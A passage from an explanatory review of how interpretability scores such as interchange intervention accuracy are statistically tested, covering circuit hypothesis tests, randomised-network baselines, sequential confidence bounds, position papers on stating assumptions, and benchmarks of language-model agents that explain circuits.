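In the seventh layer, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum IIA was between 90 and 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, the advantage disappeared. The results were clearer on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, the single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, whereas one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

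Some of this improvement comes from the freedom to choose the groups. The program chose the groups using the same swaps it used to score them, and counted only swaps between inputs in the same group. The groups also don't have to follow a rule, and without one, a combined algorithm can't predict how the network will handle an input outside the test. This is why the classifier in Li and colleagues' procedure is useful.

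### Testing circuits against random circuits

Another way to interpret a score is to ask how easily something uninteresting could have achieved it. In a significance test, the researcher rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely were it true. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed five such tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

The tests covered two circuits with known structure, built with Tracr, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Those four perform induction, identify indirect objects, choose a year later than a given one ("greater-than"), and fill in the documentation of Python functions ("docstring").

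| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejecting it counts | Result for the four found circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full network are about equally likely to do better on a random example | Against the circuit | Rejected for all four |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to its original scores | Against the circuit | Rejected for all except induction |
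| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant ones | Against the circuit | Rejected for indirect objects and greater-than |
| Sufficiency | The circuit has less than a 90% chance of matching the network better than a random circuit does | For the circuit | Rejected for all four, depending on the size of the random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit has at most a 90% chance of doing more harm than removing a random circuit | For the circuit | Rejected for all four when the random circuits come from the rest of the network |

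*Results from Shi and colleagues. The Tracr circuits passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests.*

For the equivalence test, the researchers measured how often the circuit outscored the full network, and accepted any rate statistically compatible with 40 to 60 per cent. For independence, they compared the two sets of scores with randomly shuffled pairings. For minimality, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its connections and measured the change. They repeated this at least 1,000 times to estimate how much change removing an irrelevant connection normally causes. The last two tests used 100 random circuits each.

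The circuits for indirect objects and greater-than matched the network better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of its connections. But both contained unnecessary connections. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit, without making either match the network less closely.

So these circuits are much better than random ones but fall well short of the ideal. In the equivalence and independence tests, the failures are stronger evidence than the passes, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often those tests miss a real difference. None of the five tests checks what a circuit's activations represent.

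### Testing a network against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for any method that explains a network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the large number of statistical tests found parts of the brain that seemed to respond.

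Here the null hypothesis is that the method would explain a network with random computations equally well. The researcher applies the whole method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network has an IIA of 85 per cent and 3 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researcher would then reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5 per cent level. A single randomised network, like the one in the Alpaca study, is a useful check but cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

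The paper tried this on probes, with 100 randomised networks each time. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but never significantly better than they did on the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the randomised networks only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the representations of individual words, and random layers didn't destroy it.

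The results were more positive for the locations of places in Pythia-160M. A probe could predict coordinates fairly well from the words alone, and less well from random layers. It did significantly better with the later layers of the trained model than with the random ones.

The same test would work for IIA, although these experiments didn't include it. The tester would have to repeat the search for an alignment on every randomised network. The choice of which weights to randomise also matters, because randomising all of them tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block tests only that block's contribution.

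Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. For example, the paper describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only P reproduces every answer, and so does a circuit with only Q. Neither more examples nor a preference for small circuits will help us choose between them.

An interchange intervention does distinguish the possible circuits. If the base input is 0 and we swap in P's value from an input of 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only Q predicts 0, so this swap rules it out. The reverse swap rules out the circuit with only P, which leaves the circuit with both parts. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which swaps will distinguish the possible explanations.

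### Bounds that allow for repeated checking

IIA usually comes from a sample of swaps, so it also has sampling error. With 1,000 random swaps, a simple bound puts the true IIA within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95 per cent confidence. The bound assumes that the tester chose the number of swaps in advance. A tester who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good is more likely to report an IIA that is high by chance.

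Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks. The simplest version divides the permitted risk of error, δ, among all possible stopping points. After n swaps, the risk and the margin of error are

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The risks for all values of n add up to δ. If δ is 5 per cent, the margin after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 points, so a measured IIA of 85 per cent means the true value is probably between 75.5 and 94.5 per cent.

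In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true IIA. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 when betting against it. The tester therefore rules out any value against which the gambler reaches that multiple. When nearly all swaps have the same result, the gambler wins quickly, so the range of remaining values narrows much faster.

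In this approach, the tester chooses the threshold, such as 90 per cent, so there is no single null hypothesis. Once the lower bound passes the threshold, the tester can claim that the true score is above it. Testers can also test swaps that seem likely to fail more often, as long as they give those results less weight in the average. In one experiment, doing this took longer to confirm a high score but was more useful for finding failures.

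Asiaee tested the method on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each of those units had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. The betting method needed 64 samples to establish that the true figure was at least 90 per cent, while the simpler method needed 1,141. But when each unit had a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, agreement fell to 69 per cent. Any report of an IIA therefore needs to describe the swaps as well as the inputs.

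In GPT-2's indirect-object task, Asiaee restored the activations of selected attention heads after changing the prompt. Restoring three heads recovered 96 per cent of the original behaviour, and the betting method needed 110 samples to establish that recovery was at least 90 per cent. Such bounds make a score more reliable without changing what it measures. Causal scrubbing, a different test, gave much lower scores for a proposed circuit on the same task.

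The guarantee covers repeated tests of one fixed hypothesis, and a revised hypothesis counts as a new claim. Someone who plans to compare ten versions and report the best should divide the permitted risk by ten, allowing 0.5 per cent for each version instead of 5. The bounds also wouldn't distinguish the switching network from the leaky one, because both have a true IIA of about 85 per cent.

### Stating the assumptions and the scope

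Two position papers argue that researchers should say more about what their scores are supposed to prove. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the proposed cause. For DAS, one assumption is that the search has found a real alignment and not an artefact of its own training. A high IIA alone can't show that this assumption holds.

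Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers should then list their assumptions, explain what would count against each one, and say how the conclusions would change if it were false. Lin and Liu borrow this practice from economics, where researchers still argue about assumptions but normally have to state them.

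A review of ten well-known interpretability papers found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and the other four stated none. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the measure from the assumptions behind the claim, and three more did so partly.

A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't appear. Between 19 and 26 of the papers seemed to use a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The smaller audit is better evidence about the main text, although only one person coded it and the papers weren't a random sample. It also shows that the problem is often incomplete discussion rather than no discussion at all.

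Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, which other explanations fit the same evidence, and when the result should carry over to new inputs. For example, an experiment might show that changing an activation makes a model refuse certain requests. That result wouldn't establish that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

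In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The team based this judgment partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the study doesn't show that half of the findings were wrong.

For the switching network, a suitable claim would be: "For sums of three numbers from 0 to 11, L holds x + y when x is above 0. All swaps between such inputs gave the predicted output. We haven't tested larger numbers." This is more useful than "L encodes x + y (IIA = 85%)", even though it covers fewer inputs.

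### AI agents that propose and test explanations

AI agents can now do some of this work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small transformers from InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to follow known programs. The agents received the circuit and some examples of the task, and had to explain what each of the 163 components did.

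Their system, HyVE, handles one component at a time. The agent examines the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code for an experiment, such as an ablation or an interchange intervention. It then decides whether the result supports the proposal. If not, it can propose another role, up to three in total.

| Model | Type of role correct | Description score | Task identified | Code ran without errors |
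|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

*Results from Khan and colleagues. There were five types of role. Two language models graded the descriptions, with half marks for partly correct ones, and the lower grade counted.*

The agents usually identified a component's general type of role but were much less reliable about the details. These figures include components for which the agent never found a proposal it considered supported, so they don't measure how often such proposals were right.

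The three stronger models were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, their hypotheses almost always fitted what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

Without the testing stage, Claude identified 65 per cent of tasks instead of 75, and Gemini identified 69 per cent instead of 83. For the other two models, the difference was three points or less. So testing improved the explanations, but the agents could often guess the answer without it.

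A comparison with Claude Code, a general coding agent, shows why that matters. Using the same Claude model on 31 of the tasks, it identified as many as HyVE did, but the final answers alone don't reveal that it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's explanations correct and two partly correct. The counts were six and three for GPT-5.4, and one and two for Gemini. Gemini often described a component as important because its activation was related to the answer, even when changing that activation had little effect.

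These models were available in spring 2026, so the results may understate what current agents can do. Better agents would let researchers easily test hundreds of hypotheses, but a false one would then be more likely to pass by chance. Researchers would need to record every hypothesis an agent tried, including those it abandoned, and test the final one on new swaps.
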